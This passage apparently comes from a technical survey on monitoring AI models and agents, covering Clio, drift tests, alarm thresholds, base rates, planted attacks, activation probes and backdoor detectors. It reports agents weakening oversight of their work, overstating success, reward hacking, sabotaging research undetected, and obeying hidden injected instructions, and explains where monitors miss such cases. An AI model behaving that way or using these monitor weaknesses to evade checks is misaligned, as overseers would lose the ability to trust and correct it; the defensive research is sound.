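*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system that Anthropic had already built for conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models to omit identifying details, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and uses a final model to remove any description that still contains private information. On about 20,000 synthetic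 conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. Investigations like this relax some of the privacy protections, because staff have to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. Like Hodoscope, it is poorly suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

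Anthropic has since used Clio to follow changes in how people use its models. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that the company studied about a million conversations and planned to repeat the study every six months. In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, which made it hard to notice when a badly worded question had led the tool to sort conversations wrongly.

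Clio's privacy protections are disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats. Outside auditors of Anthropic's pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

### When the average moves but no case looks odd

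An odd case is a single run that differs from the rest, whereas drift is a change across the whole population of runs and can happen without any odd cases. For example, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but mentioning a goblin would be no reason for a monitor to flag any one reply.

To detect drift, a developer can use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of cases plausibly come from the same population. Suppose a text monitor scores runs from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 40. In March, 1,000 runs have an average score of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. In June, another 1,000 have an average of 21 and the same standard deviation. No run in either month scores above 40, so the monitor flags nothing. The test compares the gap between the averages with its standard error, which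 is the amount the gap would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(5²/1,000 + 5²/1,000) ≈ 0.22

gap / standard error = (21 − 20) / 0.22 ≈ 4.5

If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The developer can be confident that the population has changed, even though a score of 21 is not unusual.

A test that finds nothing should come with a statement of what it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time. In this example that is about 0.6 points, and halving it would take four times as many runs. The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If one customer produced 300 of them, the true uncertainty would be larger, and the developer should compare customers instead of runs.

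A permutation test serves the same purpose without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The developer randomly splits all 2,000 scores into two groups of 1,000 and measures the gap between the groups. After repeating this 10,000 times, the developer checks how often a random split produced a gap of at least one point.

The average score can also stay the same while the distribution of scores changes, for example if half the runs become safer and half become more dangerous. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can detect changes in spread and shape as well as in the average. The test finds the score at which the share of runs below that score differs most between the two periods.

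For text or embeddings, a developer can compare similarities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

discrepancy = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If replies have an average similarity of 0.8 within each month but only 0.7 between months, the discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. The discrepancy would be close to zero if nothing had changed. A permutation test then shows whether 0.2 is more than chance would produce.

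Repeated testing causes false alarms. A weekly test that is wrong 5% of the time when nothing has changed will raise two or three false alarms a year, and a developer who tracks 20 measures this way can expect about 52. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, warn that such alarms can overwhelm engineers. The developer can demand stronger evidence for each alarm, or use a method designed for continuous monitoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one approach, in which the distribution of scores changes at some unknown moment and the monitor has to decide when to raise the alarm.

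The developer must also decide whether to update the reference period. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learned from one another. A fixed reference period caused alarms when agents learned legitimately, while a moving one could miss harmful change if it was slow enough.

### Finding the cause of a drift alarm

A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be in the monitor. If the developer replaced the monitor's underlying model in May, the June scores may be higher for that reason alone. The developer can check this by rescoring the March runs with the June monitor.

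New users can move the average even if the model behaves as before. Suppose coding runs have an average score of 24 and chats average 16. If coding grows from half of all runs to five-eighths, the overall average rises from 20 to 21. The developer can repeat the test separately for each kind of task, and for customers who were active in both months. If the gap disappears, the mix of work explains it.

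**A new product or setting** tends to affect one part of the traffic. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This breakdown led the company to the source, a training reward for the personality that favoured replies mentioning goblins or gremlins. But the habit had spread to replies without the personality. GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

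**A changed model** is easiest to detect by asking the same questions before and after, because differences in users' requests then can't affect the comparison. A developer usually knows when it has updated its own model, but a business that rents a model may not know when it has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services that offer models over the internet. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply, and compared the averages from one day to the next. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes gave any details.

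This test costs about 14 cents a year per service, and in experiments it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it cannot show whether the model now behaves worse, or even whether the model itself has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model on different software can cause a false alarm in a related test. Faults in a provider's systems can also change what users receive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Anthropic disclosed routing errors that had affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

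Questions about behaviour give more useful evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two rounds of tests on whether chatbots encourage delusions, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user. In October, the ratio had reversed, although the model name was the same. Different teams ran the two rounds, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both, so a difference in method is less likely to explain the change.

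Fixed questions can still miss a change if the developer asks them in only one setting. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice containing different shares of harmful advice. He asked each version 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would accept more resources or access than its task required. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

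| Harmful share of the training advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost unchanged. An operator who later switched off reasoning to save money would have got a much worse model than the one it had tested. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in a small model, so ordinary updates to larger models may not have an effect of the same size. In an earlier trial, he also found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though some of the individual scores did.

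**Misbehaviour** is the hardest cause to establish, because no statistical test can distinguish it from a harmless change in behaviour, so someone has to read the runs. A developer could use Hodoscope to compare the March and June runs and start with the actions that became more common. The distribution of scores can also help the developer choose which runs to read. The average can rise by one point because every run rose by one, or because a tenth of the runs rose by ten. If only a tenth rose, the developer should read those runs first.

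## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

A developer has to set a monitor's threshold to suit both the traffic and the people who will read the alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, so its precision is about 0.9%, and reviewers read about 112 alarms for every real one.

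### What a review team can bear

Suppose each reviewer spends six hours a day on alarms, 20 days a month. At ten minutes per alarm, one person can read 720 a month, so the company needs 14 people to read them all. With a smaller team, it has to work backwards from the number of alarms the team can read:

highest false positive rate = (alarms the team can read − real alarms) / harmless runs

| Reviewers | Highest false positive rate at 10 minutes per alarm | At 90 minutes per alarm |
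|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.15% |

These figures assume that recall stays at 90%, but the higher threshold that a small team needs would reduce it.

Some companies already run monitors at very low alarm rates. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own testers. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories. A team can read that many alerts, but the alert rate doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

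Ninety minutes of human review may not be enough for the hardest cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert ran experiments on ten research questions, sometimes honestly and sometimes aiming for a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors then reviewed the full records with AI assistance and 90 minutes per case. Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones.

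If reviewers judged the 10,089 alarms that poorly, they would escalate about 46 of the real ones and 3,100 of the false ones. Most alarms should be easier to judge, since a deleted database is more obvious than a badly designed experiment. A second opinion helps, but it doubles the work. When Shenoy and colleagues combined the best findings from two audits, the score for identifying how the expert had sabotaged a project rose from 22% to 34%. This improvement assumes someone can tell which of the auditors' suggestions are correct.

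### Base rates

The share of runs that are harmful is called the base rate, and it affects precision as much as the monitor's own error rates do:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, reports base rates from 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, agents severely weakened the monitoring or review of their work in 1.9% of sessions, and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

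A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 64% at a base rate of 1.9%, and 8% at a base rate of 0.1%. The same monitor could therefore be useful to one company but give another mostly false alarms. A developer that tests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases has to recalculate precision using the base rate in its own traffic.

Measuring a low base rate is also difficult, because it requires a monitor of its own. If the language model judging the sessions flags 1% of harmless ones by mistake, the measured rate will be about 1% even if every session was harmless. Zhang therefore refined her judge model's instructions, paying particular attention to false positives among the severe cases.

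### The unit of alarm

A false positive rate means little until the developer says what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor scores every step of a 200-step run, and each harmless step has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that a harmless run raises at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The monitor would flag about 18% of harmless runs, or 181,000 of the 999,900 in the example. To keep the false positive rate for whole runs at 1%, the rate for each step would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

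Steps in the same run are rarely independent. For example, an odd file format may raise the score of every step that touches it, concentrating the false alarms in a few runs. Without knowing how the steps are related, the developer can say only that between 0.1% and 20% of harmless runs will raise an alarm. It is better to measure the rate directly, by taking the highest step score from each of many harmless runs and using those scores to set the threshold. The developer has to repeat this if runs become longer, because a 200-step run has four times as many chances of a false alarm as a 50-step run.

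A larger unit also gives the monitor more chances to catch real misbehaviour. If a run has five harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will flag the run 97% of the time. But the stricter threshold needed to limit false alarms can outweigh this benefit.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows how much a monitor's results can depend on what counts as one case. The study tested monitors on an agent that might obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. It counted ten attempts at a task as one case, which might suit a system that retries, and then repeated the analysis with only the first attempt. For each version, it set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases. A monitor that used only the visible text and tool information caught 5 of 14 harmful cases with one attempt, but only 2 of 38 with ten.

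### When a high AUROC does not support an alarm

A monitor can have a high AUROC and catch nothing at the threshold its operator needs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 harmless runs score above every harmful run, and the other 940 score below every harmful run. The AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that flags 5% of harmless runs flags only the 50 highest-scoring ones, all of which score above every harmful run, so the monitor catches no harmful runs.

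*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found gaps of this kind in four tests. The first two rows below cover monitors that combined text with activations, and the last two cover probes alone.

| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Caught with a 5% limit on false alarms | Caught with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
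| Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether an agent will fail a browser task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The 0% recall is the most striking result, but it isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.922, because the AUROC treats each attempt separately and the recall treats ten attempts as one case. The test also had only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the study's own minimum. In the first two tests, the thresholds were stricter than the 5% limit required. The monitors flagged only 0.7% and 2.4% of harmless cases, and would have caught more harmful cases if the thresholds had been loosened to flag the full 5%.

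The monitor with the highest AUROC can therefore be the wrong choice. In the refusal test, a version trained to do well at false positive rates below 10% had a lower AUROC than the original (0.918 against 0.934), but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81% against 78%) with fewer false alarms. This kind of training doesn't reliably help, since a similar attempt at the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%.

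An average false positive rate can also hide a group of users who get most of the false alarms. With a 5% limit, the text-based monitor in the hidden-instruction test flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. A company could therefore meet its overall target while false alarms repeatedly stop one team's agents.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

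The browser test produced no valid threshold because it had too few independent harmless cases. The strictest threshold a developer can take from a set of harmless cases is the highest score among them. Suppose the true false positive rate at that threshold is above 5%. Then every one of the m harmless cases must have fallen in the lower 95% of scores, which happens with a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than a limit α, the developer therefore needs

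m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The browser test had only 23. Its later test runs contained 2,237 actions, but the harmless runs came from just 28 task templates, and actions from the same template are not independent cases.

These are minimum numbers, and a threshold set at the highest harmless score may miss most misbehaviour. With more harmless cases, the developer can choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. In the refusal test, 372 harmless requests were enough to set the threshold for the 5% limit at the twelfth-highest score.

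The five-person team that needs 90 minutes per alarm can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.03%, which takes nearly 10,000 harmless runs to establish. That is too many to check by hand, so a developer can use ordinary traffic and assume that nearly all of it is harmless. Any misbehaviour in the sample will tend to raise the threshold, which leads to missed cases rather than extra alarms.

Developers still need to set and test a threshold when the monitor is a language model that gives its own numerical score. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100 and flagged anything rated 50 or more. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2% of harmless cases and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%, partly because GPT-5 Nano gave higher ratings to everything.

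### Held-out cases and difficult harmless cases

The simplest test uses held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used for training or for setting the threshold. The developer has to remove duplicates first. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, though removing them left recall at the 5% limit at about 71%. Duplicates could matter more in other datasets, since several pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply. Quan and colleagues therefore kept each prompt entirely on one side of the split.

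Held-out examples show whether the monitor learned its training data, but real traffic will differ. To test for this, a developer can hold out a whole source, or fix the model, monitor and threshold and then test on later traffic. For example, they might set the threshold on March's runs and count false alarms in April. This also tests how the monitor handles changes such as new customers and longer tasks. A random split of March's runs would miss the effect of these changes because it would spread them evenly over both halves.

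Difficult harmless cases resemble misbehaviour, such as a security engineer's questions about an attack. They need a separate false positive rate, and the developer has to weight it by how common they are. One of Google DeepMind's probes flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 10.1% of short security questions. If security questions made up 2% of traffic, the overall rate would be

0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 10.1% ≈ 0.5%

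That is an acceptable average for many purposes, but two-fifths of the false alarms would fall on security engineers.

The developer should also test the monitor using only the information available when it has to act. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before doctors had begun to test or treat for it. The model seems to have detected the doctors' suspicion as well as the disease. An agent monitor's measured performance could be inflated in the same way if it scored whole trajectories, including the agent's apology after deleting the files. To test whether the monitor can block the deletion, the developer has to cut off each trajectory just before that step.

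### Planted cases and reported miss rates

Later traffic is good for counting false alarms but poor for counting misses. In the million-run example, the monitor misses 10 harmful runs among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers sampling unflagged runs at random would find about one harmful run per 99,000 read, on average. If they read 3,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 990 harmful runs remained.

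This is why developers plant harmful cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks among its tests, along with recorded incidents, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are real, but they are few and include only those somebody noticed. Developers can plant as many cases as they like. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100 planted cases, its true recall on cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

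The kind of attack tested matters more than the interval. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers produced the test cases.

With 100 harmful runs, that is the difference between probably missing none and missing 23. More test cases from the same source would not reveal the problem, because they would only make the estimate for that source more precise. A miss rate depends on both the monitor and the test cases, so a developer who publishes one should explain where the cases came from, report each set separately, and plan for the highest miss rate. Without this information, outsiders can conclude from a single low figure only that the monitor catches the cases the developer thought of.

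GovAI recommends that companies make planted cases resemble the attacks they might face, but the resemblance is hard to verify when there are few real attacks for comparison. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test several claims separately, including that the monitors cover every internal use of AI and that they would detect a rogue deployment. Testing coverage separately is useful because even realistic cases planted in monitored traffic cannot show that other traffic has no monitor.

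### Controls for shortcuts

A monitor may pass all these tests by detecting something that merely accompanies misbehaviour in the test data. This can easily happen when the data combines several sources. Suppose source A has 90 harmful and 10 harmless cases, source B has 10 harmful and 90 harmless, and a monitor scores every case from A at 0.8 and every case from B at 0.2. The monitor cannot tell harmful from harmless cases within either source, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each source alone, but it is 0.90 on the combined data.

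Quan and colleagues therefore report the average within-source AUROC as well as the combined figure. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the combined figure was 0.962 and the average was 0.943, so such shortcuts explain little of its success. A larger weakness appeared on two sources made up of long agent runs with tool calls, where the four strongest models that completed every test had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other sources. Length, task and type of cheating all differed between the sources, so the cause is unclear.

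The same check works for length and topic. If harmful runs in the test data are longer, the developer can compare harmful and harmless runs of similar length, or cut both to the same number of steps. For topic, the best control is a pair of cases on the same task. In the sabotage study, the same expert gave an honest and a dishonest answer to each research question, so an auditor could not use the topic to tell which answer was dishonest.

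Test software can leave clues too. In the hidden-instruction test, each prompt originally had a marker near the start that identified the case. The study replaced every marker with the same text before collecting activations, so that a probe could not learn to recognise individual cases.

A developer can find shortcuts nobody has thought of by building a crude monitor that uses only the length of a run, or only which words occur in it. Such a monitor should do badly if the test requires any understanding. In the high-stakes test, a classifier based on words alone had an AUROC of 0.940, and the probe had 0.945. Vocabulary alone could therefore account for most of the probe's apparent skill. But with false alarms limited to 5%, the probe caught 50% of high-stakes requests and the word classifier caught 38%, so the activations did help at the false-alarm rate that mattered.

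### Testing an anomaly detector on unknown failures

A developer cannot collect examples of the unknown failures that an anomaly detector is meant to catch. The usual substitute is to treat a known kind of misbehaviour as if it were unknown:

1. Gather several kinds of misbehaviour and remove all of them from the reference data.
2. Set one kind aside. Use the others to choose the layer, the features and the type of detector.
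3. Set the threshold on harmless cases alone.
4. Measure recall on the kind set aside.
5. Repeat the process for each kind and report the results separately.

The second step prevents the developer from picking a detector with labels from the test itself, which is what inflated EleutherAI's best scores.

Each kind of failure set aside from tuning also has to be broad enough to include close variants. If the developer sets aside runs in which an agent edits a test, but tunes the detector on runs in which an agent overwrites the grading program, the "unknown" failure closely resembles a known one. The developer should set aside all runs in which an agent cheats on tests.

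Separate results matter because averages hide failures, such as the near-total miss on insecure code in Feng and colleagues' tests. Quan and colleagues used a similar rotation for text monitors, training on all but one source and testing on the one left out. Training improved the average AUROC on five of the six sources, so a developer who tested on only one of those five would have missed the lack of improvement on the sixth.

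The same rotation should include harmless cases of unfamiliar kinds. The developer leaves out a language, a file format or a type of customer, then counts how many of those cases the detector flags. Without this step, a detector that flags everything unfamiliar gets a perfect score. For a tool such as Hodoscope, the developer can count how many cases a reviewer reads before finding one of the kind left out.

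Catching every known kind is limited evidence that a detector will catch the next one. If a test covers six kinds, a detector that catches only 61% of all possible kinds would still catch all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), even if the six were a random sample. They are not a random sample, because they are the kinds that somebody has already noticed or imagined.

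## Comparing the approaches on the same task

A few research teams have run different kinds of monitor on the same data, so differences between test cases cannot explain why the monitors' results differ. But one monitor may still have had better training data, more computing power or a looser threshold.

### High-stakes requests

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes monitors trained to recognise requests where the model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as questions about medical treatment or investments. Many of these requests are legitimate, but an operator might want to check the answers more carefully.

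GPT-4o wrote the training examples in a range of tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple classifier could label from giveaway words such as "minor". They tested the monitors on six other datasets, including medical notes and agents' tool calls. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half the cases in each were high-stakes.

The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned some of the text monitors, language models with 1 to 12 billion weights, on the same synthetic examples. Other monitors, with up to 70 billion weights, received only instructions. These prompted models often refused to judge a request, so the researchers checked which of two preset verdicts each model gave the higher probability.

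The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They beat the 1-billion-parameter models, both versions of Gemma 3 12B and prompted Llama 3.1 8B, but did worse than fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the largest prompted models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. Prompted Llama 3.1 8B also caught more requests than the probes at this rate, despite its lower AUROC.

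The probe needed about a millionth as much computation as text monitors with similar accuracy. This figure covers only the probe itself, because the researchers assumed that Llama 3.3 70B was already running to answer users. To use the probe on requests to a different model, an operator would have to run 31 of Llama's 80 layers on every request, which takes more computation than running a text monitor with 8 billion weights.

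The probes and the fine-tuned models were trained on the same examples. The fine-tuned models' results varied a lot between training runs, and better settings might have improved them. The prompted models were given no examples, but the researchers tried various prompts for each. GPT-4o's labels may also have favoured the probes and fine-tuned models, which could learn what GPT-4o in particular labels as high-stakes.

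The researchers also gave the probes labelled examples from the test sources. As few as 32 examples improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed prompted Llama 3.3 70B. No text monitor received these examples, so the result shows that relevant training data helps, but not that activations work better than text.

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it relied on individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but didn't flag the same question without the word "emergency". It could also miss unethical requests phrased in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

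Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini also performed nearly as well as a prompted model, with a tiny fraction of the compute. In 2025, Tillman and Mossing reported that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting. The high-stakes researchers attribute the difference from their own results to their test data, which was less like their training data, and to the effort they put into the prompts.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

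A probe did much better than prompted text monitors in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November 2026 paper by Reflection AI. The probe, called the Iris Cyber Probe, monitors the company's model Beam, which has 501 billion weights. It looks for users who want help with a cyberattack and for replies that provide it.

The probe has only about 350,000 weights. For each token, it takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's layers and reduces them to 64. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers, using a design called a minGRU:

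new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The probe uses the current token to calculate the candidate and z, which is between 0 and 1. If z stays at 0.01 for 100 tokens, about 37% of the original memory remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A smaller z makes the memory last longer, so a request can still affect the score of a tool call many messages later.

Developers often train probes on one label per conversation or turn. Reflection AI used a language model to split each conversation into chunks, each with a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and left it unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. This produced over a million labelled chunks from about 52,000 conversations. A refusal counts as harmless even when it follows a harmful request, so the probe has to learn to stop flagging harm when Beam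 declines.

A harmful chunk may have only a few revealing tokens, so training concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores:

weight of token t = e^(sₜ/0.1) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/0.1)

Here sₜ is the token's score before the probe converts it to a probability. A token that scores 0.5 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 0. In harmless chunks, the same rule lowers the scores most likely to cause a false alarm.

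Chunk labels worked much better than trajectory labels for locating harm. The researchers measured this with a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that chance is still 0.5. For harmful requests, the score was 0.90 with chunk labels and 0.64 with one label per trajectory. For the easier task of detecting whether a trajectory contained any harm, trajectory labels did slightly better (0.96 against 0.95).

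The company compared the probe with three prompted text monitors. Of the three, Kimi K3 caught the largest number of harmful chunks at the main threshold. The company set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless trajectories in a validation set. The table also includes a simpler probe that scores each token separately. The first four rows come from 6,282 new trajectories, and the other rows come from separate datasets.

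| | Iris Cyber Probe | Probe without memory | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Harmful trajectories caught | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Harmless trajectories flagged | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
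| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.65% | 0.03% |

Reflection AI did not train Kimi K3 for this task. Kimi K3 received the policy, including 42 detailed criteria, and scored each chunk in a single call with little reasoning. The probe had learned from a million labels produced by the same system that labelled the test data. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't show how much of the probe's advantage came from activations and how much from training. Testing a text model fine-tuned on the same chunks would help separate the two effects, but the company did not do this.

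The thresholds also favoured the probe at the chunk level, where it flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3. Nearly all of these false alarms came from trajectories that contained harm elsewhere, and many of the ones the researchers read looked harmful themselves. The probe still led over the same range of false positive rates, with a partial AUROC of 0.88 against Kimi K3's 0.78.

The gap almost disappeared for whole trajectories, where one flagged chunk is enough to flag the trajectory. But at a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless trajectories, the probe caught 80% of harmful ones and the best text monitor caught 73%. The probe's advantage matters more to a developer who wants to interrupt the model at the right moment than to one who reviews finished runs. But in 28% of harmful trajectories, the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful chunk.

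The text monitors did better than the probe on single requests at low false positive rates, and they flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions. The coding comparison is uneven, though, because the text monitors scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

For each new token, Kimi K3 does about 300,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe. With 64 users at once, and the probe running on a fifth processor separate from the four that ran Beam, Beam's output fell by only 0.6%. Counting that extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four processors instead, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

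### How much the original activations add

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the model produced its answer. They asked four open models to judge who was at fault in stories from an online forum, and each prompt hinted at the answer the user preferred. The models answered with a single token and no written reasoning. Each monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The researchers knew the correct labels because they had also run every question without the hint.

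The monitor was a small LoRA addition to the model that switched on only after the conversation had ended. It answered yes or no using the model's stored internal state from all layers, so its result did not depend on choosing the right layer. The researchers trained one monitor on the original conversations and another on each of three altered versions:

- **Paraphrase:** another model rewrites the story in different words.
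- **Serialisation:** the words stay the same, but the whole conversation goes into a single user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- **System prompt:** the words and format stay the same, but an added instruction tells the model that it is about to see a replayed conversation.

Each version produces different activations from similar or identical text. All the monitors had to predict what the model did in the original run. The table gives their AUROCs and those of two simpler methods.

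| | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the untrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations beat the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. In a second task, an agent reviewed a code change after reading a planted instruction to accept it, and the gain was about 0.01 on both models tested. Paraphrasing the forum stories reduced performance much more, by 0.07 to 0.10, so the exact wording mattered more than having the original run.

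The original activations helped more in the 13% to 18% of forum test cases where a paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases, but the monitor with the original activations held up best. The model's confidence, a good predictor overall, had an AUROC up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. The original activations also helped a monitor that saw only the run without a hint and had to predict whether adding one would change the answer.

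This comparison was unusually fair because the monitors had the same design, examples and training settings. But they all read activations, so it does not show how a text monitor would have done. On that question, Oldfield and colleagues cite other studies from 2026. Li and colleagues found that, on tests of factual recall, text-only methods could match systems that describe activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues found that access to activations did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations when it read only a description of the nouns and names in that question.

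*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cautions that even when adding activations to a text monitor helps, the gain is evidence only that the monitor predicts better, not that it has found a hidden state the text could not reveal. Oldfield's tests also covered only short answers with two options, and a model that conceals a plan during a long task might behave differently.

In the study, replaying the exact conversation through the model gave almost the same results as using the activations from the live run. A developer who kept the text but not the activations can therefore run a probe on old logs if they still have the model, though this means processing the text again.

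### Misbehaviour absent from training

An anomaly detector should be most likely to beat a supervised monitor on misbehaviour that the monitor was not trained on. Few studies test this, and all those below have weaknesses.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built an anomaly detector from 200 harmless examples. It measures how the activations change from each layer to the next and flags prompts with an unusual pattern of changes. For comparison, they trained supervised classifiers on the same measurements from Llama 3 8B, leaving out one type of backdoor at a time. The best classifier missed 5.6% of prompts with the trigger left out of its training, and the anomaly detector missed 9.4%.

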